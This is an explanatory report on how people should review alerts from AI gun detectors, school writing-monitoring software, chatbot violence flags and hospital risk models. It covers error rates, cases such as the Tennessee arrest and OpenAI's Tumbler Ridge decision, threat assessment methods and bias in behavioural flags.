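For gun alerts, a site could lock the outside doors if either of two reviewers confirms the alert, but send armed officers only if both do. However, the reviewers' errors are correlated, because the same object, such as a clarinet held like a rifle, can fool both of them. The correlation will be stronger if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict.

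Experiments on pairs of searchers have given mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the extra misses that come with rare targets, and another in which it didn't. In the study that found no reduction, the two searchers worked together on the same task, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A second reviewer will probably help most by knowing something the first doesn't, such as that the school is having a dress-up day, and this is a reason to put one of the reviewers there.

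### Showing reviewers more video

The face-matching experiments used still photographs, so the evidence on how much video would help comes from incidents. At Oviedo, the instrument was identified after a further look at the school's cameras. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had a short video and cancelled an alert that Omnilert's staff had forwarded.

More context can also mislead. The Oviedo student's camouflage and vest made the clarinet look more like a rifle. A reviewer probably learns most from seeing the object itself from another angle, or a few seconds earlier when the student took it out of its case. That takes a little longer, but the outside doors can stay locked meanwhile.

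### Planting test alerts

Many countries already require airports to test screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take further training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Each student did one ordinary block of 250 displays and another with 50 extra displays. For about half the students, the extra displays were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the rest, they came together in the middle, and half contained a T. After each extra display, students saw whether there had been a T and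 where it was. Students found more of the real Ts in the block with extra displays under both arrangements. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

Later experiments showed that the planted targets worked by making people think targets were more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The planted targets helped much less with finding targets that looked different from them. A firm that plants only pictures of rifles held at the shoulder may therefore do little to help its reviewers spot a pistol held against a leg.

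Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe's team inserted bursts of frequent targets in an earlier study, people found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second screener.

Improving reviewers' performance could require planting many more guns than measuring it would. The radiology experiment planted 50 cancers over nine months, which was enough to measure the miss rate but too few to make cancer seem common. In the letter experiment, one display in six was an extra one. Baltimore County's cameras would produce about 68 flags a day if they produced 50,000 in two years, as assumed earlier, so matching the letter experiment's proportion would mean planting about 14 guns a day. The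 alert software would have to keep every planted gun from reaching a school or the police, even if the reviewer confirmed it.

### Measuring each reviewer's errors

Tests with planted guns measure how often a reviewer misses a gun, and tests with planted umbrellas and phones measure how often the same reviewer mistakes a harmless object for one. The firm can also follow up real alerts to find out what the object was. It needs to run enough tests to avoid punishing reviewers for bad luck. A reviewer who misses two of 20 planted guns could have a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. If the reviewer misses ten of 100, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%.

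Regular tests can also reveal fatigue. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when someone's performance is slipping and a break is due. A firm could compare results from the first and last hours of a shift and shorten the shift if reviewers miss more at the end.

Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding the rare ones, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. If a firm paid reviewers a bonus for every planted gun they found, it would also have to deduct something for every umbrella they confirmed as a gun. Otherwise, reviewers could earn the full bonus by confirming every alert.

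## When should flagged writing lead to police or school discipline?

A school should pass flagged writing straight to police only when it suggests that someone may be killed or badly hurt before staff can reach the writer. Otherwise, staff should find out who wrote it and what the writer meant before they involve police or discipline anyone, and they will often find nothing to punish.

A reviewer usually has hours to judge a flagged sentence, compared with seconds to judge an object in a gun alert. Rereading the sentence may not help, though, because its meaning depends on who wrote it, who was supposed to read it and what came before, which the reviewer has to learn by talking to people.

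### From a student's account to the police

Gaggle, one of the largest sellers of monitoring software for schools, scans the email, documents and chats in students' school accounts. About 1,500 districts use it to monitor some 6 million students, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The software flags passages that may show suicidal thoughts, bullying or planned violence, and a Gaggle employee reviews them before the school is alerted. In an apparent emergency, the company phones school officials. If nobody answers, it may ask police to check on the student.

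Lightspeed Alert is similar and can detect words that a student types and then deletes. At a Florida arts school that tried it, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer, then deleted it. A 16-year-old who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper said "they were taken away like five minutes later", according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Deleting a threat may mean that the student reconsidered, so an alert about deleted words should show that the student deleted them.

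The first person to read a flagged passage has usually never met the student. Gaggle alerted an administrator when a student wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, Deepfake Watch reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, says EFF obtained records showing that monitoring software has flagged students for opening web pages containing *Romeo and Juliet* or the Book of Genesis. A teacher who knew what the class was studying could dismiss such alerts at once.

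### The arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and officers arrested her the same morning.

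Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. According to the family's lawsuit, her parents could not talk to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had her psychologically evaluated. The school district did not respond to the Associated Press, so the public account comes largely from the family.

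The message contained a threat to kill, so any software that looks for threats would probably flag it. But a person who read the preceding lines would have had good reason to think it was an offensive joke. Staff could have kept the girl in an office while they read the rest of the chat and spoke to her friends.

A law that Tennessee passed in 2023 may explain why they didn't. It requires anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to police immediately. If officials thought the law covered this message, they may have believed they had no choice. Such a rule has much the same effect as an automatic police referral, even though a person makes the report. But the law required only a report. Officers chose to arrest her, and they didn't need to jail her overnight to find out what she meant.

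Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". His criticism of the school is fair, but a company that sells alerts in a state with such a law can expect some of them to lead to arrests.

A school may also have no say in whether police get involved. In another case Lurye describes, a girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested her on school grounds within hours.

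### What the alerts in Lawrence were about

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, alerts about more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request and found that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms set off by homework.

That leaves a little over 400 alerts that officials thought deserved some attention. This is much better than the record of Baltimore County's gun detector, mainly because unhappy students are far more common than armed ones. But an alert can deserve attention without concerning an emergency. Officials say the software has detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that means 50, all within those ten months, about 4% of all alerts concerned an emergency.

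Some of the false alarms had consequences before anyone checked them. Gaggle's software flagged photographs from one class as possible nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' Google Drives. The principal's office then called in the students, who could show that the pictures were harmless only because some of them had kept copies on their own devices. Hiding a file until someone reviews it would give the same protection without destroying the evidence. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

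Nine current and former students sued the district in the summer of 2025. They say its searches of their files violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. The school board had renewed Gaggle's contract in July 2024 despite a demand from the students' lawyer to stop, according to *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025) in *The Budget*, Lawrence High School's student newspaper. The complaint alleges that the software flagged and seized student journalists' work. On 19 August 2025 Judge Kathryn Vratil refused to issue an emergency order against the district but noted that it had rescinded a ban on publication.

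The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which scans students' Google documents, email and stored files for lewd images and signs of self-harm or violence. It then asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it no longer used Gaggle, but did not tell her about the replacement, according to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. The students extended their complaint to the new software. The district denies violating anyone's rights and argues that two officials have qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke a clearly established constitutional rule, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*.

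The students have won a related dispute over public records. In October 2025 two student journalists requested records about the switch, and the district produced none. Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had violated the state's open records law, and in June that it had not acted in good faith. The district must pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. The rulings don't settle whether the monitoring is constitutional, but they make it harder for a district to withhold its alert records. That matters because monitoring companies don't publish their false alarm rates.

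### How often flags lead to punishment, police or help

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers for *Hidden Harms* (2022). Among those whose schools monitored students' online activity, 78% said the software had flagged students for discipline, and 44% said police had contacted at least one student at their school because of it. Both outcomes occur at many schools, but the survey doesn't measure how often an alert leads to either. A single police contact in a school of 2,000 students is enough for a teacher to answer yes.

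The evidence that alerts lead to help is mostly anecdotal. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, interviewed school staff and others who described alerts about students at imminent risk of suicide whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. Those accounts are credible, because a student may write in a document what they would never tell a teacher. But the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it helps students.

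Even a correct alert can lead to a harmful response. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health emergencies. Hospitalisation may have saved some of those students' lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil rights group SPLC, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as "a really traumatic and damaging experience". The figures don't show how many of the 72 would have accepted help voluntarily if a counsellor had reached them first.

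Polk County has more than 100,000 students, yet its safety programme received fewer alerts in four years than Lawrence received in ten months. Perhaps only the most serious alerts reached the programme, which would also help explain why such a large share ended in hospital.

### How a threat assessment team judges a remark

A threat assessment team tries to establish whether a student poses a threat, which is different from whether the student made one. Many students threaten to kill someone without intending to do it, and some attackers never threaten their victims.

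The best-studied method for assessing threats in American schools is the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed at the University of Virginia. A member of the school's threat assessment team, usually an administrator, first interviews the student who made the threat, the person it was aimed at and any witnesses. The interviewer asks exactly what the student said or wrote, what the student meant and how other people understood it.

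The team then decides whether the threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger, with no lasting intention to hurt anyone. The student can usually resolve it with an explanation or an apology. A threat is substantive if the student still seems to intend harm. Signs of this intent include a plan, a weapon, a chosen victim, an accomplice or a threat repeated over several days. If the team can't tell, it treats the threat as substantive.

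For a substantive threat, staff protect and warn the people at risk and contact the student's parents. If the threat is to kill, rape or severely injure someone, a mental health professional also assesses the student and police investigate. The team then writes a safety plan and keeps checking whether it works.

In a 2004 field test, Cornell and colleagues followed 188 threats in 35 Virginia schools. Staff resolved 70% as transient. Half the students received short suspensions, but schools expelled only three. Principals later reported that students had carried out almost none of the threats.

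In a stronger test, Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to carry on as before. Among the 201 students who made threats, those in schools using the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. They were also much less likely to be moved to an alternative school, which is what happened to the Tennessee girl.

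This is good evidence that the method changes how schools treat students, although its developers ran the study. It doesn't show that the method prevents attacks. So few threats lead to an attack that even a study of several thousand schools might not detect a difference. Also, most of the threats in the studies came to light because they worried someone. Software also flags remarks that worried nobody, so the share of real threats among its alerts is probably lower.

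A team can't give every alert a full assessment. If each assessment took three hours of staff time, Lawrence's 1,200 alerts would have taken 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. One trained staff member could dismiss alerts about homework and song lyrics in a minute or two each and send the rest to the team.

### One ambiguous message

Suppose at 9:10 on a Tuesday evening a 15-year-old boy types "after friday nobody is going to laugh at me again" into a document he shares with three classmates. The software flags the sentence. A reviewer at the monitoring firm can't tell what it means and phones the school's contact, an assistant principal.

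The assistant principal opens the whole document and its editing history to see whether the words came from the boy's account and what the others had written just before. The history may show that the four of them were joking, or that two of them had been mocking him for an hour, but it can't prove that he was at the keyboard.

The sentence could also mean that he intends to kill himself, and he could do that tonight, even though Friday is three days away. So the assistant principal phones his parents straight away, asks them to check on him and stay with him, and asks whether there is a gun in the house and whether it is locked up. This call helps whether he is a danger to himself or to others, and it does little harm if he was joking. If the parents find that he has left the house with a gun, the assistant principal should call police at once. If nobody answers, the school should try other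 relatives, then ask for someone trained in mental health crises to visit him, accompanied by police if necessary.

If he is safe at home, the team meets him before lessons on Wednesday. It talks to the three classmates separately and to a teacher who knows him. The next step depends on what the team learns.

| What the team learns | What it concludes | What the school does |
|---|---|---|
| He is singing at Friday's talent show, and his friends knew that was what he meant | A transient remark | Explains to him and his parents why it caused alarm, and closes the case |
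| Classmates have bullied him for weeks, and he wanted to scare them, but he has no plan or weapon | Possibly substantive | Deals with the bullying, tells the classmates' parents, arranges counselling and checks on him regularly |
| He has been thinking about suicide | A danger to himself | Gets him urgent care, with no discipline |
| He told one friend to stay at home on Friday and has been asking how to open his father's gun safe | A very serious substantive threat | Calls police, protects the classmates and arranges a mental health assessment |

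The sentence is the same in all four cases, so no threshold on the software's score could separate them.

### What a school needs before it punishes anyone

Discipline requires stronger evidence than a safety check does. A small chance that a student is in danger is reason enough to phone his parents, but suspending him requires good evidence that he wrote the words and that they broke a rule. Legal rules on notice and a hearing set a minimum standard for discipline.

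The flagged student may not have written the text. Natasha Torkzaban, one of the students suing the Lawrence district, told Lurye that the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In the boy's case, any classmate could have used his laptop while he was out of the room. Staff should also read the original file, since the excerpt in an alert may leave out the line that makes the joke obvious.

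A school could then ask whether it would punish the same words if a teacher had overheard them in a corridor. If not, it shouldn't punish them because software flagged them. The boy in the second row of the table may deserve some consequence for frightening people, but the classmates who bullied him deserve one too, and the software may never have flagged them.

Schools should also promise not to punish students for anything they disclose about their own distress. If students learn that writing about suicide or self-harm gets them into trouble, they will write about it on their own phones, where the software can't detect it and the school won't know to offer help.

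### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

AI companies also decide whether to report people to police for what they type, with less information than a school has. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations that may involve planned violence, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In the earlier *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

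On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, from ChatGPT in June 2025 and had not told police.

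O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The automated system detected the account, and people then considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

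Several OpenAI employees urged senior leaders at the time to alert Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and that leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It has also refused to give the province the chat records, so nobody outside the company and the investigation can judge how clear the warning was.

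If the allegation is true, human review worked but the decision-maker rejected the reviewers' recommendation, so more careful reviewers would not fix the problem. A company could instead require leaders who overrule a recommendation to explain why in writing, and let an outside expert settle the disagreement.

The imminence test also seems badly chosen. It is the right test for deciding whether to send a patrol car tonight, but the attack came eight months after the ban, so violence may well not have been imminent in June, however dangerous Van Rootselaar already was. A school's threat assessment team can keep watching a student who has no date in mind for an attack, while a company that bans an account loses sight of the user unless it finds the next account.

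### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and no longer required a user to discuss a target, a method and a time before it would refer a case. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

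According to the letter, the work with experts dates from "several months" earlier, so the looser criteria may have been in force before the attack. If they were, OpenAI might have made a referral in time by applying them to accounts it had recently banned. Any organisation that loosens its criteria should review the cases it rejected under the old ones.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of that year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI now probably starts far more of these urgent contacts than police do.

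Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not break down the referrals by country or outcome. OpenAI wrote that they were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

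The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised the idea of violence himself or was responding to something the chatbot wrote. Experts also told BBC News Brasil that whole conversations need to be examined (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). The intervention may still have saved a child's life. The case is weak evidence about the 200 referrals, though, because 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, before the quarter began.

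OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on hurting someone, and to pause accounts where this happens repeatedly. Since July, it has notified parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This gives the company an option between a silent ban and a call to police, but only for teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts.

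### Referring too little and referring too much

Whether a police referral in June 2025 would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack depends on what police would have found and what they could lawfully have done about it. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was, and the case for more referrals is easy to make after such an event. To judge whether the June decision was unreasonable, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without a referral, and how many of their owners never hurt anyone.

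One argument against referring flagged writing to police is that, with so many users, even a low error rate would produce many mistaken reports. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there are 500 million, 200 referrals a quarter is one for every 2.5 million users. If OpenAI wrongly referred even one user in 100,000, police would receive 5,000 mistaken reports a quarter, and officers who had checked hundreds of them might not take the next report seriously.

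Mistaken referrals also hurt people. Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turn up unannounced. Futurism raised the possibility of swatting, in which someone poses as an enemy and types threats so that armed police raid the enemy's home. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling anyone, including a chatbot, about violent thoughts they want help with.

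The harm done by a mistaken referral depends mainly on how police respond. Suppose OpenAI refers 1,000 people, one of whom would otherwise kill eight, and police have a one in four chance of preventing it. The referrals then save two lives on average, or about 120 years of life if each victim would have lived another 60 years. If the other 999 people each lose an hour to a calm conversation at the door, the referrals are clearly worth making. If each spends 54 days in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did, they lose about 148 years in total, and the referrals do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company can justify referring more people if police respond more gently.

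Before 2026, OpenAI's incentives probably discouraged referrals, since a referral breaks a user's privacy and nobody hears about the warnings it doesn't pass on. The lawsuits have given it a strong reason to refer anything doubtful, much like someone who checks AI gun alerts and is blamed by managers only for missed guns. It would be better to refer somewhat more cases and give police more information to judge them by. OpenAI could send the full conversation with ChatGPT's replies, state what its reviewers don't know, such as whether the user has a weapon or even owns the account, and recommend a welfare visit where nothing suggests immediate danger. Police could pass the less urgent cases to a threat assessment team that includes a mental health worker.

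OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing any of the figures that would be most useful: how many referrals led police to a real plan, how many led to nothing, and how many users it banned but did not refer went on to hurt someone.

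## What changes when the alert concerns a hospital patient?

A hospital has to involve a clinician because the person who set off the alert may be ill, and the hospital may have to treat them whatever they are carrying. Security staff should take charge while anyone can reach a weapon. Once no one can, a clinical leader, usually the charge nurse (the nurse running the shift) or the emergency physician, should decide whether to calm, treat or restrain the patient, or call police.

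A school's plan is written for people who can walk, hide and follow instructions. A patient on a ventilator can't hide, and a patient with dementia may not understand a guard's order to show his hands. When Baptist Health South Florida planned for a gunman in its six hospitals, it rejected the federal advice to "Run. Hide. Fight.", according to a 2017 article carried by SHRM, a human resources association. Its staff lock the doors, turn off the lights and stay put, but a nurse with three or four patients may not be able to hide them all.

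A school can also keep a student out while it investigates a threat, but an emergency department can't do that to a patient. A federal law called EMTALA covers most American hospitals. It requires emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and asks for an examination, and to stabilise or properly transfer anyone with an emergency condition, according to *You have rights in an emergency room under EMTALA* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

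A guard can break this rule without meaning to. In 2022 a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant came to a Florida emergency department about high blood pressure. A security guard told her that the young child with her couldn't be in the triage area, so she left before anyone examined her. The hospital paid $113,407 to settle the case, according to HHS OIG's *Holmes Regional Medical Center Agreed to Pay $113,000* (2026). A patient could also leave because a guard at a weapons scanner won't let him in with a pocket knife.

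### Screening for weapons at the entrance

Hospital scanners find weapons much more often than school scanners do. McGuire, Clements and colleagues (2025) combined 14 American studies in *Prevalence of Weapons in the Health Care Setting*. According to a summary in Lawrence Technological University's *INSIGHTS* (2026), about 4.0% of people had a weapon. Most of the weapons were blades, and only about 0.1% of people had a gun.

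Most people with a blade probably mean no harm. Two emergency departments in London, Ontario, found more than 250 knives, all legal, within weeks of installing detectors in 2025, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *More than 250 knives seized at London ERs* (2025). Visitors took the knives back to their cars or left them with staff until they went home. Hospital scanners therefore often find real weapons, but storing them is usually enough.

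Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports finding prohibited items in about 3% of nearly a million emergency department screenings at its University Hospital, compared with 0.2% of 1.2 million people screened at its hospitals' public entrances. Some of that difference may come from the scanners, since the public entrances use a newer, faster type.

The evidence that screening reduces violence is weak. *Effect of a security system on violent incidents and hidden weapons* (1999) compared one urban emergency department before and after it installed metal detectors, cameras and a guarded entrance. Staff confiscated 40 weapons per 10,000 patients, up from 24, but reported assaults did not change, according to a later review, *Managing Acute Behavioural Disturbances in the Emergency Department*. The study counted so few assaults that it could have missed a real effect. But scanners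 cannot stop most assaults on hospital staff, which involve fists, feet or teeth.

Okani and Black (2022) make a similar objection in *Comment on*, a reply to an earlier paper that favoured metal detectors. The two Yale psychiatrists cite a calculation that a person is more likely to be killed by lightning than to be the victim of a hospital shooting. That calculation used data from 2000 to 2011, and shootings have since become more common, reaching 34 in 2024. Researchers who studied hospital shootings thought weapons screening could have prevented nearly a third of them, according to AONL's *Hospital shootings climb during 25-year period, study shows*.

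About 46% of those shootings happened in car parks or elsewhere outdoors, where a scanner at the door can't detect a gun. Camera gun detection could work in some of these areas if the gun is visible. Security staff can handle an alert from the car park much as a school would. For an alert from a ward, the reviewer should also phone the charge nurse, who may recognise the object and will know whether the patient can get out of bed.

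### Predicting which patients will become violent

Some software is designed to identify dangerous patients before anything happens. *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* (Wong, Sapre and colleagues, 2025) describes a model developed with records of just over 3 million adult visits to nine emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. The model estimates each patient's risk of agitation from 50 items, including vital signs, the reason for the visit and any earlier restraint or sedation. At a hospital whose records the researchers had kept out of the training data, the model had an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if we pick at random one patient who became agitated and one who didn't, the model gives the first a higher risk 94% of the time.

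Only about 1% of visits involved agitation, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The table applies the study's error rates to 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them with an agitated patient.

| Alert when the predicted risk reaches | Alerts | Correct alerts | False alarms | Agitated patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,470 | 440 | About 1,030 | 560 |
| 20% | About 580 | 310 | About 270 | 690 |
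| 50% | About 230 | 210 | About 20 | 790 |

These alerts are far more precise than school gun alerts. But even at the lowest threshold, the model misses more than half of agitated patients, so staff can't assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

The right threshold depends on what the alert triggers. A 10% threshold may be reasonable for a quieter room or an early visit from a nurse, which do little harm if the model is wrong. At that threshold, a guard posted at the bedside would be unnecessary about seven times in ten, and might frighten a patient into the behaviour the hospital wants to prevent. No score alone should be enough to sedate or restrain someone. Wong and colleagues cite research in which up to 37% of restrained patients were injured.

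The model predicts staff decisions rather than violence itself, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as agitated if staff ordered physical restraint for violent behaviour or an injected sedative. If staff restrain Black patients more readily than white patients who behave the same way, the model can learn to rate Black patients as riskier. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in every racial group, but this can't rule out the problem, because the researchers checked the predictions against the same staff decisions.

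The model was also surprisingly precise at high thresholds. At 98%, it still caught 17% of the agitated patients with practically no false alarms. The researchers removed variables that gave away the outcome, but some of the remaining information may have entered the record after the patient became agitated. A live trial would show whether the model predicts agitation as well before it happens.

### Warning flags in patients' records

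A behavioural flag is a warning in a patient's record that staff see at later visits. People usually place these flags, so the flags show what human judgment adds to a risk assessment, including bias.

*Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) studied three Philadelphia emergency departments where any clinician could place a behavioral flag in a patient's record. Staff had flagged 4.0 of every 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 of every 1,000 white patients. Flagged Black patients waited a median of 42 minutes to be seen, compared with 33 minutes for flagged white patients, and were less likely to get a scan or an X-ray. Bias could have caused these differences, but the records didn't show why staff placed each flag.

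*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) included more information about patients' behaviour. It examined mental health visits to one children's emergency department, where social workers answered a set of questions about aggression and then chose a risk level themselves. The social workers rated 19.8% of Black patients as high risk, compared with 9.8% of white patients and 4.7% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex and insurance, the odds of a high-risk flag were 1.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

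The study's most striking result is less certain. Among patients with a history of violence but no other recorded aggression, Black patients' odds of a high-risk flag were four times those of white patients. That group included only 28 white patients, three of whom were flagged, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 13.7. The social workers may also have known things the yes-or-no questions didn't cover. Still, staff should have to give a reason when they rate a patient as more dangerous than the recorded answers suggest.

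At that hospital, a high-risk alert appears at every later visit, even if staff have since reassessed the child as low risk. A mistaken alert about a 12-year-old could therefore still affect how staff treat that patient at 17. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a team approve each flag and that flags expire after a set time, such as a year. Ohio State reviews its flags every two years. A flag should also record what happened and what helped, because "hit a nurse while delirious after surgery" is more useful to staff and fairer to the patient than "violent".

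### Who decides when security and clinicians disagree

A clinician's sign-off is not enough if the clinician simply accepts what security says. HHS OIG's *Floyd Medical Center in Georgia Settles Case Involving a Patient Dumping Allegation* (2016) describes a mentally ill man whom another hospital had sent to Floyd for involuntary psychiatric care. He arrived combative and tried to hit one of the security staff. While a nurse was fetching medication to calm him, an officer struck him in the head, and the officers wrestled him to the ground and handcuffed him. They told the nurse that the hospital couldn't safely control him. The emergency physician then cleared him medically without a psychiatric evaluation, although a psychiatrist was on call, and he went to jail.

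Security staff seem to have made the decision in practice, although it was formally the physician's. A hospital could prevent this by specifying in advance who makes which decisions and requiring the clinical leader to see the patient first.

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Move people away from a weapon and secure it | Security | A clinician tells security about anything medical that affects the approach |
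| Pause care because of danger | Security, or the staff treating the patient | Care resumes once the weapon is out of reach |
| Judge whether the behaviour has a medical cause | Charge nurse at first, then a physician | They examine the patient as soon as they can do so safely |
| Sedate or restrain the patient | Physician, or another clinician with legal authority to order it | Trained guards may help to hold the patient |
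| Call police about a patient | Clinical leader | Anyone who sees a gun or is under attack may call |
| Remove a patient from the hospital | Physician, after the required examination | Security can't order it alone |
| Lock down a ward or entrance | Security, with the clinical leader | One door stays staffed for emergency patients unless an attacker is near it |

If security and the clinical leader disagree about whether it is safe to approach the patient, staff should stay back until the most senior emergency physician on duty comes to look. This takes a minute or two, and the patient stays in the department. If they disagree about what to do once the danger has passed, the clinical leader should decide, because a guard may know better than a nurse whether a man is about to throw a punch but is much less likely to know that he has a brain injury.

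The clinical leader shouldn't be able to stop an injured colleague from calling police. California already prohibits hospitals from preventing or punishing such calls after a violent incident, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2975* (2024). The IAHSS Foundation's *Use of Force Policy, Training and Proper Technique* notes that when police are involved, CMS requires health workers, including security officers, to advocate for the patient. They could start by telling the police that the patient is ill.

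According to a notice from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services, CMS regards a guard's use of a stun gun or pepper spray on a patient as law enforcement, not health care, and expects the hospital to treat the incident as a crime and hand the patient over to police. In 2010 CMS cited a Pennsylvania hospital for using stun guns on patients, the IAHSS Foundation reports. One patient was still agitated after two hours of psychiatric medication and "came at" security. A guard who draws a stun gun can therefore turn a medical emergency into a criminal case before any clinician has made a decision.

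### How many alerts can staff absorb?

Hospital staff already hear more alarms than they can answer. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units. Of the heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that those who had recently received many needless alarms took longer to respond to the next one. Neither study identified a safe maximum number of alarms.

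Security alerts would add little to that total. In a department with 100,000 visits a year, Wong's model would raise about four alerts a day at the 10% threshold. If flags appeared at 1.6% of visits, as they did in Philadelphia, staff would see about four more a day. Nurses can probably handle eight a day if each one contains information they can act on.

Entrance scanners produce more alerts. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2025) found more than 9,500 weapons at two emergency department entrances in 2024, or about 13 a day at each, not counting alarms set off by keys and belt buckles. Guards should handle these alerts themselves and call a nurse only if the person seems ill, refuses the search or can't cooperate.

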